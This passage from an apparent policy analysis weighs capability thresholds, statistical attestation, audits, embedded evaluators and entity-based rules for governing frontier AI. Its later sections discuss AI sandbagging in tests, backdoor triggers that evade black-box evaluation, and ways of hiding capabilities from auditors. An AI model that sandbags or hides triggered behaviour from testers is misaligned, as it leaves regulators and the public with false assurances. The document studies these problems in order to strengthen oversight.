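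The two scores come from slightly different tests. In June 2026 Epoch AI released a corrected version of Tier 4 with 43 problems, as part of an update that fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty problems can lower models' scores, but they can't explain most of this rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems were faulty and no model could get credit for them, the two or three problems that the best model solved in 2025 would be less than 11% of the remaining 29.

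A standard software engineering benchmark became unreliable for different reasons. SWE-bench Verified gives a model real bugs from open-source projects and runs automated tests on its repairs. OpenAI helped create this version in August 2024, and in February 2026 it announced that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. It had audited the 138 problems that models often failed (27.6% of the set) and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct repairs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems during training.

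These figures imply that at least 82 of the 500 problems, or about 16%, were faulty. A model that wrote a correct repair every time could have scored as low as 84%. A weaker model that had memorized the published repairs could have scored higher, because it could have reproduced what the faulty tests required. Near the top of the scale, a higher score was no longer good evidence that a model was better at programming.

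A law that named either benchmark would have needed a different benchmark within a year and a half. American agencies can take longer than that to write a rule, so a test could saturate before the rule requiring it took effect. A legislature could avoid this by describing the dangerous ability in the statute and letting a testing body choose the tasks, as the Center for Data Innovation proposes. The testing body would still have to find harder tasks fast enough to keep up with the models. METR, a group that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, already considers its results above 16 hours unreliable.

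Saturation would matter less if the tasks were as hard as the dangerous activities they stand in for. If a model could break into a faithful copy of a power company's network, that would be direct evidence that it was over the threshold, and nobody would need a harder test. Most proxy tasks are easier than that, because realistic ones are expensive to build and some would be dangerous to run. Easier tasks are still good for clearing weak models. For example, a model that can't answer textbook questions about growing viruses probably can't coach a novice through the work. But if a model answers all the questions correctly, evaluators can't clear it on this evidence, and they still don't know whether it is over the threshold.

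### "Cannot rule out"

OpenAI has been in this position repeatedly. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, which can browse and act on the web, as High in biology, though it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it did the same for GPT-5.3-Codex in cybersecurity, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for the unreleased GPT-6 Astra. It named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, according to *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing it two days later. The public version refuses advanced requests about cyberattacks.

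Under a precautionary classification, safeguards apply unless the evidence shows that a model is safe, whereas under an ordinary threshold they apply only once evaluators have evidence that it is dangerous. This precaution is sensible when missing a danger would do far more harm than applying unnecessary safeguards, as it would with a biological weapon. It also lets the company act before its researchers have built a harder test.

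The drawback is that the classification carries less information. If tests can't rule out dangerous capabilities in any leading model, a careful company will put all of them above the threshold, including some that are harmless. A less careful company could conclude from the same saturated scores that nothing proves its model dangerous. The tests would not show which company was right. Outsiders would have to trust the judgement of people whose employer earns money from releasing the model or, under the American order, of an NSA director whose evidence they can't see.

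Capability thresholds therefore lose some of their advantage over compute thresholds as models improve. Tests that separate models well identify dangerous ones better than training compute can. But once every leading model passes the tests, a regulator with a compute threshold can still check the developer's calculation of training compute.

### Warning levels, precursors and risk estimates

A company can prepare for this by setting a warning level below the dangerous one. Google DeepMind calls its warning levels alert thresholds. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for helping with cyberattacks but not the dangerous level. A warning gives the company time to build safeguards and prepare harder tests before it needs them.

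How much time a warning level gives depends on the speed of progress. OpenAI first classified a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026 and first classified one as Critical about seven months later. Two levels may therefore be only one or two releases apart. The warning level also needs its own test, which will saturate earlier because its tasks are easier.

Evaluators can also look for precursors, simpler abilities a model would need before it could do something dangerous. Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, propose breaking each dangerous capability down into precursors and ranking them by how close they are to that capability. For example, a model that could survive on its own outside its developer's control might first need to be able to earn money, rent a server and copy its parameters there. Evaluators can test each ability separately and track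 how many a new model has.

Testing for precursor abilities works only if the evaluators have thought of every route. A model that couldn't earn money might steal access to a server instead, and would then be dangerous without one of the supposed precursors. False alarms are also likely, because renting a server is an ordinary task many customers want a model to do. A model might also have every ability on the list and still fail to combine them over several days of work.

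A risk threshold would replace the list of abilities with a limit, set by a company or government, on how much harm it will accept and how likely that harm may be. Regulators of aviation and nuclear power set limits this way. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, consider this more principled than a capability threshold because it addresses the harm directly. A risk threshold can also account for safeguards and who has access, which a capability score leaves out.

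Suppose a government will accept a new model only if it adds at most 1 in 1,000 to the yearly risk of a mass-casualty attack. Analysts think that ten groups a year would attempt an attack, and that the model would raise each group's chance of success from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. The added risk is then ten times 2 in 10,000, or 1 in 500 a year, which is twice the limit. If only three groups would try, the added risk falls to about 1 in 1,700, which is within the limit. The model is the same in both cases, and no test of it can show how many groups would attempt an attack.

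Koessler and colleagues accept that estimates like these are too unreliable to decide most cases. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to set their capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. Anthropic did something similar in its trial when it turned a judgement about acceptable risk into a limit of 2.8 on a ratio of test scores. Deriving the limit from risk gives a company a better reason for choosing it, but the company still needs a test that can tell which side of the limit a model is on.

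## The case for continuous statistical attestation

A capability test usually ends in a yes or a no, even when the evidence supports neither. In Anthropic's weapons-planning trial, the true ratio could have been above or below the limit, given the margin of error. OpenAI has put models in its highest danger levels because it couldn't rule out the danger. A third option is to report this uncertainty openly and regulate on that basis. A regulator would ask how often a model succeeds at a given set of tasks, how sure the tester is of that figure, and when someone last checked it, instead of asking whether the model is a frontier model.

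Suppose a law requires extra safeguards for any system that breaks into a simulated company network in more than 8% of attempts. The law covers a small distilled model that succeeds 20% of the time, however little computing power its developer used, but not a huge model that succeeds 1% of the time. If the developer adds a tool that makes the small model better at hacking, the old figure is no longer valid, and a new test measures the change. The figure also shows how close a system is to the limit, unlike a pass or fail result.

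### A failure rate fixed in advance

Levy and Perl (2026), two researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, propose the most complete certification scheme along these lines in *Bounding the Black Box*. They begin by noting that the EU's AI Act and the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) both expect developers to keep risk at an acceptable level, but neither gives a number for "acceptable" or a method for checking it. Aviation has both. A critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of at most 10^-9 per hour, or once in a billion hours, and manufacturers have to show that their designs meet this limit.

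Levy and Perl also doubt that ordinary benchmark scores can fill the gap. They cite earlier work, which Perl co-wrote, in which small formatting changes made leading language models switch between refusing and obeying harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time. A model could therefore pass a safety benchmark in one format and fail it in another.

Levy and Perl's scheme has two stages. In the first, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability and an input domain, the range of conditions in which the system has to work. For a camera, the domain might include glare and dirt on the lens. Levy and Perl compare the failure probability to a speed limit. Engineers can estimate how many deaths to expect at each speed, but they can't work out how many a society should accept.

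In the second stage, a tester samples inputs from the domain and calculates an upper bound on the system's failure rate. The system passes only if this bound is no higher than the rate the authority set. The tester doesn't need to see the model's parameters, so an outside body can repeat the work. After a material update or a change in operating conditions, the developer must have the system retested against the same two settings. The authority fixes these settings before anyone sees a result, so a developer can't choose a standard to fit its system's results.

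### How RoMA and gRoMA estimate the rate

For the second stage, Levy and Perl use two existing tools. Levy and Katz (2021) designed the first, *RoMA*, to measure how robust an image classifier is to small random changes in an image. Given a photograph of a cat that the classifier labels correctly, RoMA might make 1,000 copies and change the pixels in each one slightly and at random. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the highest confidence given to any wrong label, such as "dog". A copy counts as a failure if this confidence exceeds a chosen level, such as 60%.

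Failures are usually too rare to count directly, so RoMA estimates their frequency from the shape of the scores. It first checks whether the scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. If they don't, it rescales them with a standard formula and checks again. If the second check also fails, it stops without a result. If the scores pass either check, RoMA uses their average and spread to calculate how often a wrong label's score would exceed 60%. In one example, the average was 0.499 and the standard deviation 0.059, which put the 60% mark about 1.7 standard deviations above the average. Levy and Katz calculated that 95.91% of disturbed copies would stay below that mark, so about 4% would fail.

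Without the rescaling, fewer than 13% of the 10,000 test images gave bell-shaped scores. With it, RoMA produced a result for about 82% of images in one experiment and 90% in another. RoMA gave no result for the remaining images, and the classifier may handle them less well than the others.

A RoMA score applies to a single image. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) extended the method to a whole category, such as airplanes. The tool samples images from the category, drops any that the classifier already gets wrong, runs RoMA on the rest and averages the scores. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound how far this average is likely to be from the true average. With 100 images per category, airplanes scored 99.91%, and cats and ships scored lowest at 99.52%. The calculated chance that a score was off by more than five percentage points was below 0.16% in every category.

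These scores are less reassuring than they look. The classifier mislabelled 6.3% of ordinary test images, and gRoMA leaves such mistakes out. The error calculation also understates the uncertainty. Hoeffding's inequality requires limits that no individual score can fall outside, which here are 0 and 1, but Levy and colleagues used a narrower range estimated from the scores themselves. With the full range and 100 images, the inequality guarantees only that the chance of overstating the average by more than five percentage points is at most 61%.

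There is some direct evidence that RoMA's estimates are accurate. *Towards Robust LLMs* (Levy, Ashrov and Katz, 2025) compared RoMA with an exact method on six small artificial networks, and the two methods' results never differed by more than one percentage point. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks with about 300 neurons, the exact method failed to finish within 24 hours, whereas RoMA took less than 16 minutes.

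An error of one percentage point is acceptable for choosing between two classifiers, but it is ten million times larger than aviation's limit of 10^-9. On a bell curve, an event with that probability lies about six standard deviations from the average, while the most extreme of 1,000 samples usually lies only a little more than three away. To certify a system to the aviation standard, a tester using RoMA would have to assume that the curve keeps its shape far beyond the observed samples.

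### The automatic-braking case

Levy and Perl illustrate their scheme with a car's emergency braking system, which uses a neural network to recognise pedestrians. They adopt the limit of 10^-9 failures per hour and divide it among glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise in the sensor, weighting each cause by how often a car encounters it.

Suppose a car meets glare in 2% of its driving hours and has a scratched lens in 1%, while sensor noise is always present. The system fails at a rate of 10^-8 per hour in glare, 3 × 10^-8 with a scratched lens and 4 × 10^-10 from noise. The weighted total is 2 × 10^-10 + 3 × 10^-10 + 4 × 10^-10 = 9 × 10^-10, slightly below the limit.

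To check the real rates, a tester would collect photographs in which the network correctly finds a pedestrian, add the three kinds of disturbance and run gRoMA. If the upper bound were too high, the developer could see which disturbance was responsible, retrain the network and repeat the test.

Levy and Perl call this a proof of concept, but they report no measured failure rate and no verdict on any real braking system, so the case is better read as a description of how certification would work. One practical problem is that the limit is per hour, while RoMA measures failures per image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour, and someone would have to decide how many misread images amount to a missed pedestrian. Another problem is the number of tests. By Hoeffding's inequality, keeping the margin of error below 10^-9 with 99% confidence would take about 2 × 10^18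 sampled images.

### From small disturbances to general-purpose models

RoMA and gRoMA sample small changes to inputs the tester already has. They can show that a system behaves consistently under slight changes to a familiar question, but not what it can do with a new one. Levy and Perl don't claim otherwise, and they list governing general-purpose models as an open problem.

The evidence from language models is thin. Levy, Ashrov and Katz tested RoMA on two versions of a 110-million-parameter model that only classified sentences as positive or negative. When they replaced words with similar ones, the scores followed a bell curve for 82% of sentences in one version and 75% in the other. When they introduced typing errors, the scores didn't follow a bell curve even after rescaling, so the formal guarantee no longer held. The estimate was still close, at 94.44% for the better version against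 a true figure of 94.61%. But RoMA needs a short list of labels and a single runner-up score to analyse, and a chatbot that writes whole programs has neither.

The method also treats disturbances as accidents, such as a scratch on a lens, but a person who wants help with a cyberattack will try many requests and keep the ones that work. A frontier rule also has to limit how often a system succeeds at something dangerous, whereas a braking certificate limits how often a system fails at its job.

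Levy and Perl's two stages can apply to a general-purpose model even though their tools don't. An authority can choose a set of dangerous tasks and a tolerable success rate. A tester can then give the system a random sample of those tasks and count its successes, which doesn't require a bell curve.

### What an attestation would contain

Other proposals contribute most of the remaining parts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) warns that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. It proposes that every conclusion come with the conditions it depends on, and lapse or drop to a lower status automatically when those conditions change. NIST's road map for its new testing programme (2026) contains a format for results that includes the dataset, task, model, metric, score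 and uncertainty.

The table puts these parts together in an example whose model, test and assessor are invented.

| Part of the attestation | Source of the idea | Invented specimen |
|---|---|---|
| Exact system and harness | Brundage and colleagues | Model Q, version 7.2, without its misuse filters; a command line, no internet access, eight hours per task |
| Task population | Levy and Perl; NIST | A random sample of 200 tasks from a secret set of 5,000; in each, the system tries to take over a server in a simulated company network |
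| Protocol and elicitation effort | Brundage and colleagues | The assessor filed its plan before testing; two specialists spent three weeks improving prompts and tools on separate practice tasks; one attempt per task |
| Estimate and range | NIST; Levy and Perl | 12 successes, or 6%; 95% confidence interval from 3% to 10% |
| Decision rule | Levy and Perl | Clear the system only if the top of the range is at or below 8%. Result: not cleared |
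| Expiry and re-test triggers | Brundage and colleagues; Levy and Perl | Valid for 90 days; lapses at once after further training, a new tool or a longer time limit |
| Signatory and access | Brundage and colleagues | Example Assurance, after four months with internal records and staff interviews; no access to the company's other unreleased models |

Model Q's estimated success rate is 6%, below the 8% limit, but the assessor doesn't clear the model because the true rate could be as high as 10%. If the assessor had run 1,000 tasks and found the same rate, the upper bound would have been about 7.7% and the model would have passed. A developer that thinks its system is safe can therefore pay for more testing to try to show that.

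The range accounts only for chance in which tasks were sampled. If the two specialists overlooked a tool that would have doubled the success rate, the range would be narrow but wrong. The attestation therefore has to describe the elicitation effort, so that a reader can judge whether three weeks' work by two people was enough.

*AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) argues that public evaluations should report what a system does reliably, where it fails and how much remains unmeasured. Jake Taylor helped set up the federal AI safety effort at NIST. He has a commercial interest in such requirements because he now runs Axiomatic AI, whose business is AI with verifiable results. Under his proposal, federal agencies could start without a new testing law by refusing to buy an AI system unless the seller supplied evidence of what the tester checked, how, and with what uncertainty.

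### How much the assessor has to take on trust

A confidence interval can't show whether the developer gave the assessor the right system. Model Q's range would be just as narrow if its developer had supplied a weaker version than the one it sells. Brundage and colleagues address this problem with four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much the auditor can check independently. They describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

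| Level | Time and access | What an auditor can detect | What an auditor can miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; outside access to several versions, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that take skilled elicitation; hidden systems; deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
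| 2, moderate | Months; deeper access to key systems, internal records, interviews | Selective reporting; differences between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere in the company; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; full access to all models and continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring or hardware; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
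| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, surprise inspections, checks on the hardware itself | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At the second level, auditors begin to check that the model they tested is the one the company has deployed. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026, they thought only the first level was achievable immediately. They thought the third might be possible by early 2027 and the fourth by late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

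They also want auditors to examine the whole company. A developer may have test versions, customer-specific versions, and internal tools with wider permissions than its public product. An accurate attestation for the public product would not cover these. An assessor who looked only at released products would have missed the unreleased OpenAI model involved in the Hugging Face breach.

### NIST's secret test data

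NIST began building one part of such a system in July 2026, when it launched its AI Technology Evaluation programme. Outside experts supply unpublished datasets, developers volunteer their models, and NIST runs the tests in a closed environment. This prevents developers from training on the test data, which was one of the faults that undermined SWE-bench Verified. NIST publishes the results with measures of uncertainty.

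The programme is still small and doesn't yet address catastrophic risk. It started with three tests, on quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomic data and events in video, and had results from a single model. NIST warns in its *FAQs* that a model's performance on these tests may not carry over to new data or tasks, and that a published result is not an endorsement. NIST can carefully measure a submitted model on data its developer has never seen, but because companies choose which models to submit, it can't use the programme to find a more capable version that the developer has kept back.

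Taylor wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, to publish frontier-model evaluations alongside the government's classified cyber benchmark. He answers the objection that publication would help adversaries by saying that the encryption methods protecting federal systems are public too. The comparison works for test methods, because other experts can criticise them once they are published, but it works less well for the tasks, which lose their value once models can train on them. An attestation could combine a public method with secret tasks, as NIST's programme largely does.

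### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators are meant to see more than what a company hands over to an outside assessor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised in September 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month, both companies signed the voluntary White House accord, which commits its signatories to independent auditors or evaluators.

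Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for the work and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to avoid depending on any one client for much of their revenue. They also note that an auditor hoping for repeat work has a reason to be lenient even if its fee doesn't depend on the result.

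A stronger arrangement followed on 15 October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a team from the non-profit METR access similar to an employee's. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly like those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic has also encouraged its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

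METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can require it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR can tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it agrees with the removal. SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit, by contrast, carries out narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish them. Readers of an attestation would need to know which terms applied, because an evaluator that needs permission might have found something alarming and been unable to publish it.

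OpenAI has moved more slowly. In October it dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. On 16 November the company signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) considers the assessors credible but concludes that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman promised.

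Access like METR's helps most with checking whether the company is showing the assessor everything that matters, which a confidence interval can't establish. But access doesn't provide a measurement by itself. An evaluator could read every internal document and still have no good estimate of how often a model can break into a network. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, made a similar point, saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

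These arrangements also last only as long as the companies want them. A law could make outside scrutiny permanent, and the verifier requirement in the July text of the FRONTIER Act would do this for the very largest developers.

### Who chooses the line

A range by itself doesn't trigger a legal duty. If a system's success rate is somewhere between 3% and 10%, the law still has to specify whether its developer needs extra safeguards. Statistical attestation therefore needs a cutoff too, and as with a compute threshold, systems just above and just below it will be treated differently.

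The people who draw this line, however, have to choose openly how much error they will tolerate. Under the rule in the specimen, a system whose true success rate is above 8% has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. A legislature that finds that chance too high can demand a stricter test. It could also reverse the rule and impose safeguards only when the bottom of the range is above 8%. That would shift the burden of uncertainty from the developer to the public, because it would exempt Model Q and many systems that really are over the limit. By contrast, the 10^26 threshold has no stated error tolerance, and the public can't debate the government's cyber thresholds because they are classified.

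Levy and Perl think a public authority should make this choice before testing starts and record its reasons. They acknowledge this will be difficult. Aviation experts debated for decades before arriving at their figure, while many uses of AI have no accident record to learn from and no agreement on what failure rate is acceptable.

The choice is even harder for dangerous capabilities. Nobody knows how many real attacks would follow from an 8% success rate in simulated networks, so officials would need the kind of risk estimate that Koessler and colleagues consider too unreliable to decide most cases. They would also have to revisit the figure whenever testers replaced saturated tasks with harder ones, because 8% on the new tasks would reflect a different level of ability.

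A government also needs a threshold because it can't require an attestation for every model when even the lowest assurance level costs several hundred thousand dollars. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a law could require audits of the companies that transparency laws already cover. In California, New York and Illinois, that would mean using a threshold of 10^26 operations to decide which companies have to be tested.

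## The case against resting regulation on behavioural tests

Capability thresholds and statistical attestations both rely on behavioural tests, in which testers give a model tasks and record what it does. Some researchers doubt that such tests can justify a legal finding that a model is safe, however carefully the testers choose the tasks and report the uncertainty. Most of these sceptics want testing to continue, but they object to exempting a developer from extra safeguards because its model failed to complete a dangerous task in a test.

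### What a failed attempt shows

Tests can set a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper one, according to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. If a model fails to break into a test network, its testers know only that it failed with those prompts, those tools and that much time. Further training or better software might let it succeed, and testers have no accepted way of knowing when they have found the most a model can do. In one case the paper cites, new tools raised GPT-4 Turbo's success rate at exploiting a type of memory flaw from 5% to 71%. A confidence interval doesn't solve this problem, since Model Q's upper limit of 10% held only under the assessor's conditions.

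Still, a failed attempt to find a dangerous ability is some evidence of safety. Suppose officials think there is a 30% chance that a model has such an ability, and skilled testers then fail to find it. If those testers would find it nine times out of ten, the chance falls to about 4%. If they would find it only half the time, the chance falls to about 18%. But nobody knows which detection rate is closer to the truth.

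How good testers have to be depends on the threat. To rule out misuse, they need to find only what attackers could get a model to do. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this is possible in principle if testers have advantages over attackers. For example, testers might remove a model's safeguards and train it further on dangerous tasks, while the public gets only monitored access. But anyone who stole the model's parameters or downloaded an open-weight model would have the same advantages. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety for an open-weight model than for a well-protected closed one.

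When a model acts on its own, it isn't enough for testers to outdo human attackers, because the model might use abilities the testers never found or deliberately do badly in tests (sandbagging). Testers can counter sandbagging by training the model on examples of the skill they want to measure, but they can't do this for skills no human has, such as finding a new kind of security flaw.

Behavioural tests also rely on proxy tasks, which may not match the ways a model could cause harm. If a model answers 60% of the questions in a random sample from a cybersecurity test, testers can expect a similar score on the rest of that test. They can't assume a similar success rate in real attacks, because those aren't sampled from the test. A low score is reassuring only if the model would need the tested skill to cause harm. A model that writes poor attack code might still get into a company's network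 by persuading an employee to reveal a password.

### Crash tests and chatbots

*Beyond Benchmarks* (Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues, 2025) argues that product regulation works because a causal theory connects test results to later performance. Engineers can infer from one crash test at 56 km/h that a car should also protect its passengers at 40 km/h, because force equals mass times acceleration and a slower crash involves a gentler deceleration. Drug regulators similarly use pharmacology to decide which patients a trial should include. No such theory exists for deep learning, the method behind today's language models, and nobody can say in advance which patterns in its training data a model will rely on.

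Stanovsky and colleagues imagine a regulator testing a talking toy with six requests, three dangerous and three harmless. All the dangerous ones contain the word "help", as in "Can you help me build a bomb?" A model that refused every request containing that word would get a perfect score, but it might still answer a child who said "provide instructions for building a bomb". They conclude that nobody can currently know whether a benchmark of any size indicates how a model will behave in future.

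That conclusion is too strong. A large random sample of children's real requests would include many dangerous ones without the word "help", so it would show how often the toy goes wrong on them, whatever shortcut the model had learned. Clinical trials work partly this way, since they can show that a drug helps patients on average before anyone understands how. Stanovsky and colleagues acknowledge that regulated drugs have side effects for unknown reasons. Regulators need theory when they want to extend results beyond the group they sampled, for example from adults to children. This still seriously limits behavioural tests of frontier models, because attackers look for requests that nobody thought to test.

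Another objection is that developers will keep adjusting a model until it passes. Fresh secret tasks stop them from fitting the model to particular questions, but repeated attempts still raise the chance of a lucky pass. Under Model Q's rule, a version whose true success rate is just above the 8% limit has up to a 2.5% chance of passing. If a developer submitted 20 such versions for separate tests, the chance of at least one passing could reach about 40%. A regulator would therefore have to count failed attempts too.

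Levy and Perl cite *Beyond Benchmarks*, an earlier paper co-written by Perl, for the claim that language models switch between refusing and obeying. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports no experiments of its own and does not contain their figure of 5% to 20%. The two papers' conclusions conflict less than they first appear to, because Levy and Perl certify behaviour only within a stated range of inputs.

### Behaviour that tests rarely trigger

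*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026), a preprint about testers who see only a model's inputs and outputs, gives a mathematical version of the sceptics' case. It considers two models that behave identically except on inputs called triggers, where the safe model stays safe and the unsafe one causes harm. Triggers are rare in testing but common in use. For example, a company might test a self-driving car mostly in dry weather and sell it to someone who lives where it snows.

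| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| m | Number of tests, drawn at random | 150 |
| ε | Largest possible share of test inputs that are triggers | 0.001 |
| δ | Smallest possible share of real inputs that are triggers | 0.2 |
| L | Extra harm on a trigger, on a scale from 0 to 1 | 1 |

In this example, the unsafe model's risk in use is at least δL, or 20 percentage points, higher than the safe model's. The chance that all 150 tests miss the trigger is (1 − ε)^m = 0.999^150, or about 86%. When that happens, both models give the same results, and no analysis can tell them apart. Any estimate of the risk will then be wrong by at least half the gap for one of the two models. If the tester is equally likely to have been given either model, the estimate will be that far off at least half the time. Multiplying these factors gives the main bound:

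average error ≥ (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

Whatever method a tester uses, its average error for at least one of the two models is at least a quarter of the risk gap multiplied by the chance that every test misses the trigger. Here that is 0.05 × 0.86, or about 4.3 percentage points. With about 3,000 tests, the trigger would have a 95% chance of appearing at least once, and the bound would fall to about 0.25 points. But if the trigger never occurs in testing, for example because the model misbehaves only on a real customer's network, ε is zero and the bound stays at 5 points however many tests anyone runs.

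The result requires the two models to behave identically on every input that isn't a trigger. Srivastava constructs a worst case and doesn't claim that ordinary training produces such models. A real unsafe model might also behave differently from a safe one on other inputs, which would give testers some evidence of the problem.

Testers don't have to sample at random either. A tester who suspected a problem with snow could take the car to the mountains. For testers who choose each input after seeing the earlier results, Srivastava proves a bound of (εL/4)(1 − mε), or about 0.02 percentage points in the example. The bound is so low because the proof uses triggers that are as rare in use as in testing, which leaves little risk for the tests to miss.

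To get a strong result against testers who choose their inputs, Srivastava assumes that the people running the system can produce the trigger with a secret key and that no one else can find it in any practical amount of time. This assumption fits a deliberately planted back door better than an accidental flaw.

### Looking inside the model

Srivastava recommends combining tests with monitoring after release, safeguards built in during training, and access to the model's internals. The preprint analyses a probe, a tool that reads a model's internal activity and flags when a trigger has changed the model's behaviour. If the probe is right 90% of the time both with and without a trigger, then by Srivastava's formula about 62,000 inputs from real use and as many from testing are enough to estimate the risk to within five percentage points with 95% confidence.

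The calculation is a better argument for collecting realistic inputs and continuing to monitor models after release than for using probes. If the harm is visible in the model's outputs, a tester could, by Hoeffding's inequality, reach the same precision by scoring its answers to about 740 real inputs. The proof still contains an abandoned first attempt, so other mathematicians should check it before a regulator relies on it.

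Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, compare testing a model only from the outside to doing biology without a microscope. They want external evaluators to have more access, from a few internal signals to all the parameters. With some of this access, evaluators can trace which internal features produce an answer, or look for unusual patterns left by a hidden back door. They could search for these patterns without knowing the back door's trigger, which would get around the problem in Srivastava's theorem.

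Giving outsiders this access creates a risk of theft. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer evaluators to work at the developer's offices, but in March 2025 they considered this unfeasible. METR's researchers now have office space at Anthropic, so a developer can at least host outsiders.

Stanovsky and colleagues doubt that methods for studying a model's internals are ready for regulatory use. Even proving that a language model will start every sentence with a capital letter, whatever the input, is an NP-complete problem, and no known method for solving such problems stays practical as they get larger. Evaluators may find evidence of a particular danger inside a model, but they can't yet prove that the danger is absent.

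### Stated assumptions, safety cases and human approval

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes making developers publish the assumptions behind their tests. For an existing model, it lists three: the testers have considered every way the model could cause harm, a model that fails the proxy tasks would also fail at the real ones, and the testers have brought out the model's full abilities. It lists seven more for predicting what future models will do. Outside experts would review the developer's reasons for each assumption, and development would stop if those reasons weren't good enough.

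This would make it harder for a company to hide a weak argument behind a precise score. But Barnett and Thiergart think several of the assumptions can't currently be justified for models acting on their own, so honest reviewers might have to stop frontier development immediately. If a government wasn't willing to do that, reviewers would face pressure to accept weaker reasons.

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, in which the developer supports a main claim with smaller claims, each backed by evidence. Suppose a company claims that its model won't help anyone attack a power grid. It might argue that the model can't find the necessary flaws, that filters block most requests for help and that staff would quickly notice suspicious accounts. A reviewer can see that the second and third claims would fail if someone stole the parameters. The first claim still depends on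 tests of the model, so a safety case can also miss abilities that the tests didn't reveal.

Stanovsky and colleagues would regulate AI according to how it is used. In high-risk uses such as medical devices, a person would have to oversee the AI and take responsibility for it, even if the model scored very well on tests. Low-risk products would carry warning labels like those on cigarettes. They address malfunctions and set misuse aside. Requiring a human overseer would not stop a hacker who approves each step of their own attack. Human approval can fail even in hospitals, and they warn that overseers might become a "rubber stamp". Levy and Perl later made a similar point, citing research on how people overseeing fast automated systems tend to trust them too much.

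### Duties on the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, proposes instead to decide whom a law covers based on the company. As an illustration, it suggests covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. Including planned spending avoids the gap in the AI Kill Switch Act, which uses only the previous year's earnings.

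They object that using dangerous capabilities as the trigger would give developers a reason not to look for them, since finding one would bring new legal duties. This is a serious problem when companies choose their own tests, though a law could reduce it by requiring outside testers to look. Under an entity-based rule, a developer can't escape coverage by not testing its models.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also argue that "there is no such thing as a safe model per se". Some dangers come from the company around the model. An employee might sabotage its security systems, or a foreign government might steal a training method that would let it build its own powerful models. Tests of the company's current models wouldn't reveal either danger. A law aimed at the developer could require background checks and better protection for research secrets. Ball and Ramakrishnan leave open how strict these duties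 should be, from basic disclosure to something like the constant inspection of nuclear plants.

Another advantage of Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal is that the law wouldn't have to define what counts as a new model. Developers would disclose major new abilities at regular intervals, and report any decision in between that was likely to add a substantial capability or risk. An attestation, by contrast, lapses after a material change, so companies and regulators will argue about which changes are material.

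A company could try to avoid the rule by dividing its research spending among subsidiaries. Courts can already treat related companies as one, and with so few frontier developers, such a scheme would be easy to spot. A harder problem is a dangerous model from a company that spends much less than $1 billion on research. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer if dangerous abilities spread to many smaller developers. A capability test could identify such a model if someone were required to run the test.

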